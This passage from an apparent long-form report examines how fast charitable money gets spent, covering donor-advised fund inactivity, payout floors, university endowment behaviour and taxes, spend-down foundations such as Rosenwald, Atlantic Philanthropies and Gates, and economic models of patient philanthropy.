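| Heist and colleagues | Three years, 2020–2022 | 9 percent | 22 percent |
| Study reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy | Four years | 11 percent | 14 percent |

The studies covered different accounts, but the different lengths of time they covered probably explain some of the disagreement. An account that makes a large grant every third year looks idle in two years out of three but active over a longer period. The national study may also be too favorable, since programs with embarrassing numbers had less reason to volunteer them.

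In the national data, the mean payout was 18 percent, twice the median. Half of the accounts held less than $50,000, according to the DAF Research Collaborative. NonProfit PRO's *The DAF Research Collaborative Releases Independent National Study on Donor-Advised Funds* adds that 45 percent of the inactive accounts had opened in 2020 or later, so some of their owners may not have started giving yet. It also reports that the inactive accounts were smaller than the active ones, so the share of accounts that are idle probably overstates the share of money that is idle. But the four-year study found that the biggest accounts, which matter most for the total, distributed their assets more slowly.

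### A foundation can meet its floor with a grant to a fund

Grants to donor-advised funds count toward the 5 percent, so the foundation in the earlier example could send its whole $478,600 for 2026 to a sponsor on the last permitted day, and the family that runs the foundation could advise the new account. The foundation would have met the legal requirement even though no working charity had received anything. The limit on gifts to organizations that a foundation controls doesn't prevent this, because the sponsor legally controls the account even if the family chooses every grant.

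Foundations may have good reasons for grants to donor-advised funds, such as giving anonymously or avoiding the cost of handling many small gifts, but these grants move money from a pool with a payout floor to one without. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), critics at the Institute for Policy Studies, complain more generally in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the biggest donors prefer funding intermediaries to supporting charities directly.

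### Bills to set a deadline

In 2014 Dave Camp, the Republican chairman of the House tax committee, drafted a rule that would have given sponsors five years to distribute each contribution, with a 20 percent tax on whatever remained. In 2021 Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act. Under that bill, donors could have taken the income tax deduction immediately if the money was to be distributed within fifteen years, or chosen a deadline of up to fifty years and received the deduction only when the money went to a working charity. Sponsors would have owed a 50 percent tax on money still in an account after its deadline. Smaller accounts at community foundations would have been exempt.

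The King–Grassley bill would also have stopped a foundation from counting a grant to a donor-advised fund toward its required payout unless the fund paid the money out by the end of the following year. Congress passed neither proposal.

A fifteen-year deadline forces an account to empty, whereas an account that pays out 5 percent a year may never run out. But a donor could pay out nothing for fourteen years and still meet the deadline, and at 7 percent annual growth $100,000 would become about $276,000 by the end of the fifteenth year. The option of delaying the deduction is better designed, because donors get no tax benefit until they pay the money out.

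Sponsors and their allies reply that there is little to fix. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor-Advised Funds* cites average payout rates of about 18 percent to more than 20 percent, and says grants almost doubled in five years to nearly $55 billion in 2023. Many sponsors also have policies on inactive accounts. A representative of community foundations told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most such foundations start making grants from an account after it has been inactive for some period, often three years.

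The high average is good evidence against the claim that donor-advised funds as a whole are hoarding. It doesn't resolve the complaint about individual accounts, and a policy against inactivity won't catch a donor who makes one small grant every couple of years. *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggests a milder measure, ranking sponsors publicly by the share of assets they deploy so that they compete to give rather than accumulate. This would also miss individual accounts, since the sponsor in the example above would rank well despite its six idle accounts.

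### Why universities have endowments

Among donor-advised funds, those sponsored by universities and hospitals have the lowest payout rate, 10.4 percent in 2024, according to Chariot, a company that processes gifts from such funds. Universities spend a smaller share of their own endowments, usually 4 to 5 percent a year, and Congress has never required them to spend any. Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, give the usual reason, that forced spending might leave an organization that provides services unable to meet its payroll and other obligations. The Filer Commission, a private commission on philanthropy, nonetheless proposed in 1977 that the foundation payout rule be extended to all endowed nonprofits, including universities.

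In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990), the law professor Henry Hansmann thought endowments needed explaining. Businesses borrow much of their capital, but in 1988 Yale owned its buildings outright and had another $2.1 billion in investments. Hansmann wrote that each dollar added to an endowment is a dollar less for teaching and research now, or a dollar more in tuition. Donors had not required all of this saving. In 1985, universities could legally have spent about a third of the average endowment.

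Universities usually justify endowments as fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin described trustees as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present", who should spend only what the endowment can sustain forever. Hansmann replied that future students will probably be richer than present ones, as present students are richer than past ones, so saving for them takes from the poorer group to help the richer. Saving could still make sense if investments grow faster than incomes, and endowments had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation while income per person grew about 2 percent. But that would justify saving as efficient, not fair, and universities would have to weigh those returns against the returns on research and teaching, which are also investments in the future. Hansmann also rejected the argument that universities should save because education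 keeps getting more expensive, since rising costs are a reason to buy more education now.

Hansmann found a better case for an endowment as a reserve, because universities can't sell shares or easily dismiss tenured professors. By his estimate, Yale's endowment could have replaced all of the university's federal funding for twenty years. Yet when costs rose and support stagnated in the 1970s, Yale drew down only 2.2 percent a year, net of new gifts. Hansmann acknowledged that the stock market had fallen badly, making it a poor time to sell, but he still found little evidence that universities used endowments mainly as reserves.

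An endowment can also protect a university from outsiders. After losing state money in the early nineteenth century, partly because of religious disputes, Harvard and Yale built endowments whose income supplied more than 40 percent of their revenue by the 1840s. Harvard then came under the influence of the Boston businessmen who had paid for its independence. Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) quotes a modern defense of endowments on similar grounds by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who values institutions that can produce knowledge without obeying markets or elections. Tait returned to the question in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (2025), when universities faced new political pressure and a possible large tax increase.

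Hansmann also suggested that trustees may come to treat a growing endowment as "an objective in its own right". Many come from business and know more about investments than about teaching, and an endowment's size is easier to measure than the quality of an education. He couldn't tell whether endowments were too large, and he thought it premature to limit them by law. Twenty years later, economists could use two market crashes to test his suspicion about trustees.

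### What universities did after market losses

Most universities set their payout as a percentage of the endowment's average value over several years, so a university that follows this rule will spend a larger share of its endowment after a crash. Suppose the rule is 5 percent of a three-year average, and the endowment is worth $80 million, $90 million and then $100 million. The payout is $4.5 million, or 4.5 percent of the endowment. If the endowment then falls to $80 million, the three-year average is still $90 million and the payout is still $4.5 million, which is 5.6 percent of the endowment.

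In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) examined how universities change endowment payouts after market gains and losses. If endowments exist to smooth spending, a loss should have little effect on that year's payout, and gains and losses should have similar effects. If endowments are reserves, universities should draw on them more heavily in bad times. If universities value the endowment for its own sake, they should cut payouts after losses without raising them equally after gains.

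The working paper by Brown and colleagues covers about 200 American universities that award doctorates, with payout data from 1993 to 2009. That period includes the collapse of technology shares in 2001–2002 and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. They measured each shock as the endowment's gain or loss relative to the university's total costs, since a loss matters more where the endowment funds more of the budget. They compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, which removes the effects of national conditions and state budgets.

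In the simplest version of the analysis, a 10 percent loss reduced that year's payout by about 8 percent, while a 10 percent gain had no statistically significant effect. At the 69 universities whose exact spending formulas the economists knew, a loss equal to a tenth of the yearly budget pushed the payout rate about half a percentage point below the university's own formula.

They also compared each endowment's value with its value when the university's current president took office. The cuts occurred almost entirely at endowments within 10 percent of that starting value, perhaps because presidents did not want to leave a smaller endowment than they had inherited. At other endowments, losses had no significant effect on the payout rate. Some states' laws restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but accounting for those limits barely changed the results.

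After a loss equal to a tenth of its budget, a university had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track professors that year than it otherwise would have, and a further 6.1 percent fewer the next year. Support staff fell by 6.5 percent in the first year, while the number of administrators didn't change significantly.

Rosen and Sappington dispute the finding of hoarding because Brown and colleagues treated every positive return as good news, even one the university fully expected. About three quarters of the observations counted as positive shocks, and many were small, while the negative ones came mostly from two severe crashes. That could make responses to losses look stronger than responses to gains. Rosen and Sappington predicted each endowment's value from its value in the previous two years and counted only the deviation from that prediction as a shock. Among more than 700 institutions,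 an unexpected 10 percent rise in value increased the following year's payout by about 13 percent, and an unexpected 10 percent fall reduced it by about the same percentage. Neither had a significant effect in the same year.

Their definition of a shock is better, and their result makes it hard to call American universities in general hoarders. But they studied a much broader group than the doctoral universities in the earlier paper, and their objection doesn't easily explain why the cuts clustered around the endowment value that a president had inherited. A reserve is also supposed to be useful in a severe crash. Neither study found that universities drew more dollars from their endowments after the endowments fell, and Brown and colleagues found no consistent sign that universities used endowments to make up for lost government money.

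Donors seem to behave differently. *Understanding Donor-Advised Funds* (Heist and Vance-McMullen, 2019) found that grants from these funds held up fairly well in recessions and that payout rates rose. State laws that discourage charities from spending more than 7 percent a year may explain part of the difference. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (Gilbert and Hrdlicka, 2015) models 7 percent as a spending cap and finds that the cap harms the universities that most value their own teaching and research.

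### The Senate inquiry of 2007 and 2008

By 2007, endowments and tuition had both grown quickly. The Senate Finance Committee took testimony on endowments that September. In January 2008 its chairman, Max Baucus, and its senior Republican, Grassley, wrote to 136 universities with endowments of at least $500 million, asking how they set tuition and financial aid and how much of their endowments they spent. Later that year Grassley held a roundtable with Representative Peter Welch on using endowments to make college more affordable. Possible remedies included a mandatory payout like the one for foundations.

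Universities answered that they were keeping their spending steady and saving for later generations, and that the richest of them already gave generous aid. They also said a mandatory payout would interfere with their independence, and would create legal problems because donors had restricted much of the money to particular purposes.

Some universities did spend more. Harvard announced a large expansion of financial aid in December 2007, and in January 2008 Yale said it would raise spending from its endowment by more than a third. Political pressure may have contributed, but both had also just had several years of excellent returns, and rich universities compete with one another on aid. Then the financial crisis cut endowments by about 23 percent, and Congress lost interest. The threat of a payout rule had lasted about a year, which was too short to show whether it could raise spending permanently.

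The criticism resumed when markets recovered. In 2016 Representative Tom Reed proposed making universities with large endowments put at least 25 percent of their investment earnings into student aid, but Congress chose a tax instead.

### Taxing accumulation and requiring payout

The December 2017 tax law imposed a 1.4 percent tax on the net investment income of private universities with at least 500 tuition-paying students and endowments of at least $500,000 per student. Some proposals for the 2025 tax law would have raised the rate to 21 percent for the richest universities. The final version kept the 1.4 percent rate for endowments of up to $750,000 per student, and set rates of 4 percent for those up to $2 million and 8 percent above that. It also exempted universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students.

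There is little reason to think the 2017 tax raised spending. For an endowment that earns 8 percent, a 1.4 percent tax on income is about 0.1 percent of assets, too small to notice among ordinary year-to-year changes in payout. The new rates apply to tax years beginning after 2025. Universities with a July-to-June year have been paying them only since July 2026, so it is too early to measure any response.

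Even a heavy tax on investment income would be a poor way to make a university spend more. Take a university with a $10 billion endowment that earns $800 million in taxable income and spends 4.5 percent of its assets, or $450 million. A 5 percent payout floor would require it to spend another $50 million on teaching, research or student aid. An 8 percent tax would instead send $64 million to the Treasury, and the university would owe the same amount that year whether it spent $450 million on its mission or nothing.

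The tax slows the endowment's growth and makes saving less attractive by lowering the return, but it also makes the university poorer. With inflation at 3 percent, the university could spend 5 percent a year before the tax without shrinking the endowment in real terms. After the tax, it earns 7.36 percent and can spend only about 4.4 percent. If its trustees insist on preserving the endowment, as Tobin said they should, they will respond to the tax by spending less.

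A tax can encourage spending if it falls on money that an organization has failed to spend. The penalty on private foundations works this way, and so would the 50 percent tax in the King–Grassley bill. The university tax creates a similar incentive only near its thresholds, because crossing one raises the rate on all of a university's investment income. A university with 5,000 students and a $10.05 billion endowment is just above the threshold of $2 million per student. It could halve its tax rate by spending an extra $50 million or by enrolling 25 more students.

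## Foundations that set a closing date: Rosenwald, Atlantic Philanthropies and Gates

A payout floor or a tax on investment income still lets a foundation or university last forever. Some donors have gone further and told their foundations to spend everything by a set date and then close, which is called a spend-down. But trustees can meet a closing date and still leave most of the spending until the end, as with the fifteen-year deadline proposed for donor-advised funds.

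A fund of 100 that earns 7 percent a year and must close after twenty yearly payouts can make equal payouts of about 8.8. But its trustees can also pay out 5 percent a year for nineteen years and give away the rest in the twentieth. The last payout would then be about 136, some twenty times the one before it and more than half of everything the fund gave. The trustees may also be able to move the closing date, so its effect depends heavily on who can change it.

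### Julius Rosenwald's objection to perpetual endowments

Julius Rosenwald made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the segregated South. In 1927 he reorganized his foundation, the Julius Rosenwald Fund. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he hired a professional manager, Edwin Embree, brought in trustees from outside the family, and set term limits for every trustee except himself. He gave another $2 million, which brought the fund's assets to $20 million in 1928. He also directed the fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death.

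The gift attracted publicity, and magazines asked Rosenwald to explain himself. He agreed to write two articles, one for the popular *Saturday Evening Post* and one for the more intellectual *Atlantic Monthly*, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. He disliked endowments, which he called "perpetuities". He thought later generations could pay for their own needs, and that organizations with no end in sight turn into bureaucracies. My Jewish Learning's *Julius Rosenwald* quotes a passage in which he wrote that donors who hoped a perpetuity would give them "a kind of immortality on earth" would fail. The Alicia Patterson Foundation quotes his grandson as saying that Rosenwald and Embree also believed philanthropy could experiment and take risks that governments could not.

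The fund's assets doubled to $40 million just before the stock market crash of October 1929. Until the crash, a trustee could have made a strong case for letting the money grow. Rosenwald died in 1932, which set the deadline at 1957. The trustees finished spending the fund in 1948, nine years early.

Rosenwald attached his instruction to a new gift, and a condition on a gift usually binds trustees more firmly than a policy they adopt themselves. This condition was never tested in court. The term limits may have helped too, since a trustee who has to leave anyway has less reason to keep the foundation open.

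### How Atlantic Philanthropies closed

Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, established Atlantic Philanthropies in Bermuda in 1982. The foundation gave anonymously until it decided to spend down, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Feeney had a more personal reason than Rosenwald for spending down. He wanted to see the benefits of his giving during his lifetime, an approach he called "giving while living", according to Duke University's *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies*.

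Atlantic Philanthropies' board decided in 2002 that the foundation would eventually close. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that Atlantic would make its last grants in 2016, then send the remaining payments, monitor the work and share what it had learned. Some programs would end sooner, depending on where the best opportunities lay and whether the results seemed likely to last. Atlantic kept to this timetable and closed in 2020. It spent more than $8 billion in total, according to Giving Compass.

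Atlantic kept its closing date but changed its plan for the final years. It had meant to spend the last three or four years winding down its existing programs, as The NonProfit Times' *The Long Goodbye* recounts. In 2012 and 2013 the board instead created a final phase called Global Opportunity and Leverage. Atlantic closed the core programs in 2014, cut staff, and saved much of the remaining money for a few very large grants. These often ran to eight figures, according to Proscio's *A Foundation Confronts Its Final Priorities*. The last "big bets" included the Atlantic Fellows programs.

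A board that votes for a limited life can presumably vote to undo it, so Atlantic's closing date was formally less binding than Rosenwald's. But Feeney was alive and wanted the foundation to close. Atlantic had also told the public and its grantees when it would end, and from 2010 it had a consultant, Tony Proscio, publish progress reports with Duke University. Every program it closed and every employee who left made the decision harder to reverse. In *Feeling the Pressures of a Limited Life*, Proscio observes that more and more decisions become irreversible as the end approaches. He presents this as pressure on the board, but it also helped Atlantic keep to its closing date.

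### The Gates Foundation's changing date

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates planned from the beginning for their foundation to close. They have changed the date several times:

| When | Closing rule | Closing year if French Gates lives to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Several decades after the founders' deaths | Not fixed |
| November 2006 | Within 50 years of the last trustee's death | 2104 |
| By September 2022 | Within 20 years of the last death among the founders and Warren Buffett | 2074 |
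| September 2022 | About 25 years away, as a stated hope | 2047 |
| May 2025 | December 31, 2045 | 2045 |

Robelen (2006), in *Gates Foundation to Close Up 50 Years After Trustees’ Deaths*, reported the fifty-year rule. The trustees then were the two founders and the investor Warren Buffett, and French Gates, at 42, was the youngest. The foundation has described the later twenty-year rule inconsistently. In 2022 a spokesperson told GeekWire that the twenty years would run from the death of the last of the three, but the 2025 announcement, reproduced in Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress* (2025), mentions only Gates's death.

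Each change moved the closing date earlier, whereas the commitment problem would suggest delays. In an essay explaining the latest change, Gates quoted the industrialist Andrew Carnegie's line that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced", and wrote that there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people. He also thought that the foundation could reach its goals sooner if it increased key investments and gave its partners more certainty. He called Feeney one of his heroes.

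The Gates Foundation's 2045 closing date is not firmly fixed in law. A foundation spokesperson told GeekWire in 2022 that the founders could work with the governing board to change the foundation's governing documents, and in 2025 the board wrote the new timeline into the charter. A future board could presumably amend it again. The foundation also describes the plan slightly less firmly than its founder does. It estimates that it will spend the endowment by "roughly" the end of 2045.

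### What the foundation has spent since the announcement

The Gates Foundation gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years. In *My new deadline*, Gates promised to double that over the next twenty, an average of at least $10 billion a year. The money is to come from the existing endowment and from 99 percent of his remaining fortune, which was worth about $107 billion in May 2025, according to PBS (2025).

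The foundation's yearly budget has risen only slightly so far, from $8.74 billion in 2025 to a record $9 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation set that target for 2026 in 2022, three years before Gates announced the new closing date. Beaty (2026), in *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws*, reports that the foundation will hold its budget at $9 billion for five years and expects to raise it after that. If so, nearly all the acceleration will come after 2030.

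Meanwhile the endowment is still growing. A separate entity, the Gates Foundation Trust, holds the investments and transfers money to the foundation. The trust's *Financial Statements* show that its net assets rose from $77.2 billion to $89.2 billion during 2025, the year of the announcement. The trust transferred $5.3 billion to the foundation that year, but gained $12.2 billion from its investments and received $4.6 billion in shares from Buffett.

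A budget of $9 billion is about 10 percent of the Trust's assets, twice the legal floor. But adding the $107 billion that Gates has promised and still holds himself brings the total to about $196 billion, and $9 billion is only 4.6 percent of that. If all this money earned 6 percent a year, it would grow to about $209 billion even after five years of $9 billion budgets, and the foundation would then have to spend about $20 billion a year to finish by 2045. That estimate is rough, because most of Gates's fortune is in investments whose value changes, but Inside Philanthropy's *Think the Gates Foundation Is Too Influential?* similarly found in 2023 that $9 billion a year might never exhaust the money. To close on time, the foundation would need a budget about 50 percent larger, perhaps peaking at twice the current level or more.

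The foundation may have good reasons to start slowly. New vaccines take years to develop, and to double its grants at once it would have to find many more good projects. But the plan puts most of the spending in the years when Gates will be in his late seventies and eighties, and if the later increases don't happen, the foundation will reach 2045 with a large sum unspent.

### Buffett's "irrevocable" pledge

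The Gates plan depends partly on a promise of future gifts, and the foundation recently lost a similar promise from Buffett. In 2006 he pledged a yearly gift of shares for life, as long as at least one of the Gateses remained alive and active in the foundation. To prevent deferral, he required the foundation to spend each annual gift in the year it arrived, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. He wanted the money spent promptly by people he knew to be "capable, vigorous, and motivated" (CNNMoney, 2007).

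Buffett gave the foundation about $48 billion over nearly two decades. He stopped in July 2026, after the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that described Epstein's contacts with Gates and the foundation's staff. Gates has not faced any criminal accusation. *Buffett accelerates $6B giving plan, drops Gates Foundation from list* (Randall, 2026) cites a CNBC calculation that the original schedule would have brought the foundation close to $4.5 billion that year, or half its annual budget.

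Buffett had written in 2006 that he was "irrevocably committing" to the gifts. Ray Madoff, the law professor who also studied donor-advised funds, told Stempel that a promise of a future gift isn't legally binding unless the donor gets something in return. She thought the foundation might still have a claim, because Buffett had told it that it could expand in reliance on his pledge, and it might have done so to its detriment. The Trust's 2025 accounts, issued two months before Buffett stopped giving, treated the pledge as conditional and listed no future gifts among the assets.

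Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, Warren Buffett is quietly* that the foundation replied that it remained financially strong and would carry on to 2045 with the support of Gates's $200 billion commitment. That commitment has the same weakness, at least for the money Gates hasn't yet handed over. He has far more reason than Buffett to keep his word, since it's his own foundation, but much of the plan for the next two decades depends on his intentions and the terms of his will.

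Buffett now says that his remaining shares, worth more than $140 billion, will go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. That deadline applies only to his gifts to the foundations, which could still hold on to much of the money.

### Costs and gains of closing

Foundations that are closing have paid for much of the research on how foundations close. Atlantic funded Proscio's reports through a grant to Duke. ThinkAdvisor's *9 Facets of Limited-Life Foundations’ Plan to Spend Down* (2017) covered a Center for Effective Philanthropy study supported by a foundation that was due to spend down by 2020. This funding makes the sources' accounts of problems more believable than their accounts of successes.

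Atlantic's grantees had long notice, and the foundation had a reputation for withdrawing its support carefully. Many grantees found other donors or shrank to fit a smaller budget. But the foundation acknowledges that others struggled to find new donors or to raise the matching funds that some grants required, and that a few faced difficult mergers. Fourteen years passed between the board's decision and the last grants, so a faster closing would probably have hurt more grantees.

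Staff are also hard to keep in an organization that is about to close. Atlantic had to let most people go while keeping those it needed at the end. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Operating for Limited Life* (2020) devotes a section to this problem. The timing was awkward because the last phase was what Proscio (2014), in *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies*, calls a "labor-intensive finale". From 2014, staff could apply for twelve-month fellowships funded by Atlantic, which gave them somewhere to go next. The Gates Foundation has started much further ahead of its closing date. It plans to cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030 and to keep operating costs at or below $1.25 billion a year, about 14 percent of its budget.

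A foundation that still has a lot of money in its last few years must make large grants, so it risks making them hastily. It also won't be around to fix the ones that fail. Atlantic's board chose this route deliberately and had some time to prepare, but it gave up the usual safeguard of making a modest grant and seeing how it goes before deciding whether to make a bigger one.

A closing foundation may also drop work before anyone knows whether it succeeded. In 2022 the Gates Foundation committed $460 million to a program meant to improve the economic prospects of 50 million people in the United States. The foundation has since decided to end the program and told Beaty that it hadn't specifically assessed its impact against that goal.

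A closing date also has advantages. A foundation that doesn't have to preserve its capital can make grants that would be reckless for a permanent one, as Atlantic did with its final grants. A deadline also forces a foundation to choose its priorities. The Gates Foundation now plans to put at least 70 percent of its funding over twenty years into preventing the deaths of mothers and children and controlling major infectious diseases. It has promised to keep its budget steady whatever markets do, whereas the research universities that Brown and colleagues studied cut payouts when their endowments fell.

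Closing within the founder's lifetime leaves little room for later trustees to spend the money in ways the founder would have hated. Feeney lived to see Atlantic close, but Rosenwald's trustees ran his fund for sixteen years after he died. A deadline also doesn't stop the founder or the board from changing course, as happened at Atlantic in 2012.

A closing date may matter less than either side supposes. Francie Ostrower surveyed 850 foundations and found it difficult to tell limited-life foundations from traditional ones, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). If the date is decades away, trustees can apparently behave much as they would without one.

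### The case for a permanent foundation

Defenders of perpetual foundations can point to needs that nobody foresees. The governments of several rich countries cut their foreign aid sharply in 2025, and the United States refused to fund Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. A global health foundation that had closed in 2020 could not have responded. Rosenwald replied that new donors would appear, and the Gates fortune, made decades after his death, is good evidence for his view. But new donors choose their own causes, so an unpopular cause that loses a loyal foundation may never find another.

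Closing a foundation can also waste its staff's experience. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, says that its early work on American schools didn't have the effect it wanted, and the foundation is now trying a different approach. People who saw an expensive idea fail are useful when someone proposes it again. Atlantic tried to preserve what it knew by publishing it, which helps, but readers may have questions that the authors didn't think to address.

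The strongest evidence for perpetuity is the trouble that some of Atlantic's grantees had. A hospice, a legal aid group or a long scientific study may need money every year for decades, and it can plan better if its main funder isn't about to close. Permanent foundations drop grantees too, but they rarely drop all of them at once. A closing foundation could solve the problem by giving its grantees endowments of their own, but then the money would still be held in perpetuity, just by different trustees. Buffett ruled this out for his own fortune. "Nothing will go to endowments", he wrote in a letter that the Capital Research Center quotes.

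It is also possible to believe that most foundations should close but not want the law to require it. A study of the debate for the Capital Research Center (1998) argued that no foundation should last more than 25 years after its donor's death, but opposed any government limit on the grounds that the choice belongs to the donor. Leaving the choice to donors is easier to defend if causes differ in how long they need money. Gates expects polio to be eradicated within a few years, after which a foundation devoted to eradicating it would no longer need an endowment, but dying people will still need hospices.

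## When waiting is right: models of spending now or later

Benjamin Franklin planned further ahead than Rosenwald, Feeney or Gates. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, on terms that kept part of the money invested for two hundred years. *Investing to Give*, a 2020 report by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, traces the idea to a parody by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour. In the parody, Franklin favored letting money grow for centuries and then spending it on utopian projects. The real Franklin was amused, thanked Mathon de la Cour and used the idea in his will.

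The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. At that rate, £1,000 grows to about £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, a short history of the bequests, quotes these projections from the will and compares them with what happened:

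| | Franklin's projection | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first century | £131,000 | $391,000 | $172,350 (by 1907) |
| After the second, in 1990 | £4,061,000 | $4.5 million to $5 million | about $2 million |

Both funds fell short, partly because the apprenticeship system died out and the funds lost their borrowers. Boston gave up on the loans and bought shares. In 1908 it used Franklin's money and a gift from Andrew Carnegie to create a technical school, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Franklin Institute of Technology*. The Boston fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss' *200 Year Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. Philadelphia gave $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, which received another $850,000 after the fund's second century, according to The Franklin Institute's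 *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*.

When the wait ended, there were disputes over how to use the money. Philadelphia's own share was about $520,000, a figure that Woltman (1990) also reported in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*. Philadelphia first decided to spend it on promoting tourism, but after a public outcry, a panel recommended training young people in trades and applied sciences. In Massachusetts, the highest court divided the money between the city and the state, but the legislature overturned the ruling and gave the money to the technical school.

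Nobody can say whether Franklin did more good this way than he would have by spending £2,000 in 1790. But the loans were useful while the fund grew, and his cause had no deadline, since young people still needed training in 1990. If he had wanted to fight an epidemic in the 1790s, the fund's later growth would not have helped.

### The best rate for a single funder

In 1928 the British mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey developed a model of how fast to spend a fund that earns interest. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of donations, applies it to charity in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*. He assumes that one funder pays for a whole cause, or that all its funders act together. The result needs four symbols:

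- *r* is the yearly return on the fund after inflation.
- *d* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future good loses value in the funder's plans, for instance because the money may be lost before anyone uses it.
- *n* measures diminishing returns. When yearly spending doubles, the good done by the last dollar falls by half if *n* is 1 and by three quarters if *n* is 2.
- *s* is the share of the fund to spend each year, which the funder wants to find.

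Under the best plan, the funder can't do more good by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar saved for a year grows by *r* but loses value at the rate *d*, so saving it gains *r* − *d*. To cancel that gain, the good done by the last dollar must fall by *r* − *d* each year. It falls *n* times as fast as spending grows, so spending has to grow by (*r* − *d*)/*n* a year. The fund must grow at the same pace, or it will either run out or pile up unspent. A fund that earns *r* and pays out *s* grows by *r* − *s*, so

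*r* − *s* = (*r* − *d*)/*n*, and therefore *s* = *r* − (*r* − *d*)/*n*.

(The formula treats growth as continuous, so its yearly figures are approximate.)

When *n* is 1, the best payout rate equals *d*, whatever the return. A higher return lets the funder buy more later, but an extra dollar will then do less good because the funder will be richer, and the two effects cancel. In this case, a funder with a discount rate of 1 percent should spend 1 percent a year. If it learns of a new 10 percent yearly chance that its money will become useless, it should spend 11 percent, even though a fund earning 7 percent will then shrink by about 4 percent a year.

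With a 7 percent return and other values of *n*, the best rates are:

| Diminishing returns (*n*) | Best rate when *d* is 1 percent | Best rate when *d* is 11 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below zero | 15 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent | 11 percent |
| 2 | 4 percent | 9 percent |

If the rate is below zero, waiting is always better than spending, so no best plan exists. This was true for the trustees who could always turn $100 into $107, because they assumed that each dollar would do the same amount of good no matter how many they spent.

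Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to care less about people because they live later. A funder who agrees with him will base *d* on practical risks. Dickens includes the chance that money becomes useless, that someone seizes it, that later trustees abandon the founder's aims, and that the best opportunities become scarcer. He roughly estimates 0.1 percent a year for seizure and 0.5 percent for the failure of a long-lived institution. He gets 0.1 to 3 percent, using forecasts from around 2020, for an AI that either ends humanity or makes everyone so rich that donations no longer matter.

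These numbers make it hard to defend a single payout floor as the best rate for every foundation. If *n* is 1, a 5 percent floor is five times what a fund with a 1 percent discount rate should spend, and less than half of what a fund with an 11 percent discount rate should spend.

### Why a patient funder may spend nothing

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for patient philanthropy, which means investing money, perhaps for centuries, until giving it will do the most good. He explained it in the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Most people prefer benefits now to benefits later, so they pay interest to anyone willing to wait. If the cost of helping someone rises by 2 percent a year and a fund earns 5 percent, the longer a patient funder waits, the more people it can help.

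Trammell's argument is stronger when funders differ in patience. Suppose two funders support the same cause, each has 100 and earns 5 percent, and *n* is 1. The patient funder has a discount rate of 1 percent, so it wants the cause to receive 1 percent of their combined 200, which is 2. The impatient funder has a discount rate of 4 percent, so it spends 4 from its own fund. That is already twice what the patient funder thinks best for now, so the patient funder spends nothing. It starts giving only after about 27 years, when its fund is three times the size of the other and the impatient funder's spending has fallen to 1 percent of the combined total.

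In a written reply to a listener under *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world’s current problems*, Trammell estimated that a perfectly patient funder would wait about fifty years before spending, alongside an equally rich funder with ordinary impatience. For a cause as broad as raising people's living standards, he thought the wait might be on the order of a thousand years, and he conceded that the fund would probably not last that long.

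The impatient funder can also respond by spending faster, since it has less reason to save if it expects someone else to pay for the later years. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that for every dollar a small donor saves, a large funder of the same causes may spend roughly a dollar more. He suggested that a patient donor could instead promise to match whatever the impatient funder spends, say, twenty years from now, which would reward that funder for slowing down.

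The same offsetting weakens a payout floor. If the law makes the patient funder pay out 5 percent now, the impatient one can cut its own grants and save the difference, so the cause gains less than the rule appears to require. But this depends on the cause having another large funder. Founders Pledge warns that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million, because a donor that size changes how much the whole field spends. A charity with tens of billions of dollars can't assume that other donors are meeting present needs, which matters in the dispute over how fast OpenAI's nonprofit should give.

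For smaller donors, Founders Pledge estimated the effect of investing $1 million for ten years instead of donating it immediately. It multiplied the expected financial return by the chance that the money would still reach good causes and by the change in how much good a dollar could do. Waiting had a 70 percent chance of doing more good, and did nine times as much on average. But the 90 percent range ran from a tenth as much good to almost forty times as much. The high average came mainly from experts' guesses that donors would discover much better opportunities, and the experts didn't all agree. Founders Pledge later started a $1 million fund for patient donors, as it reported in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*.

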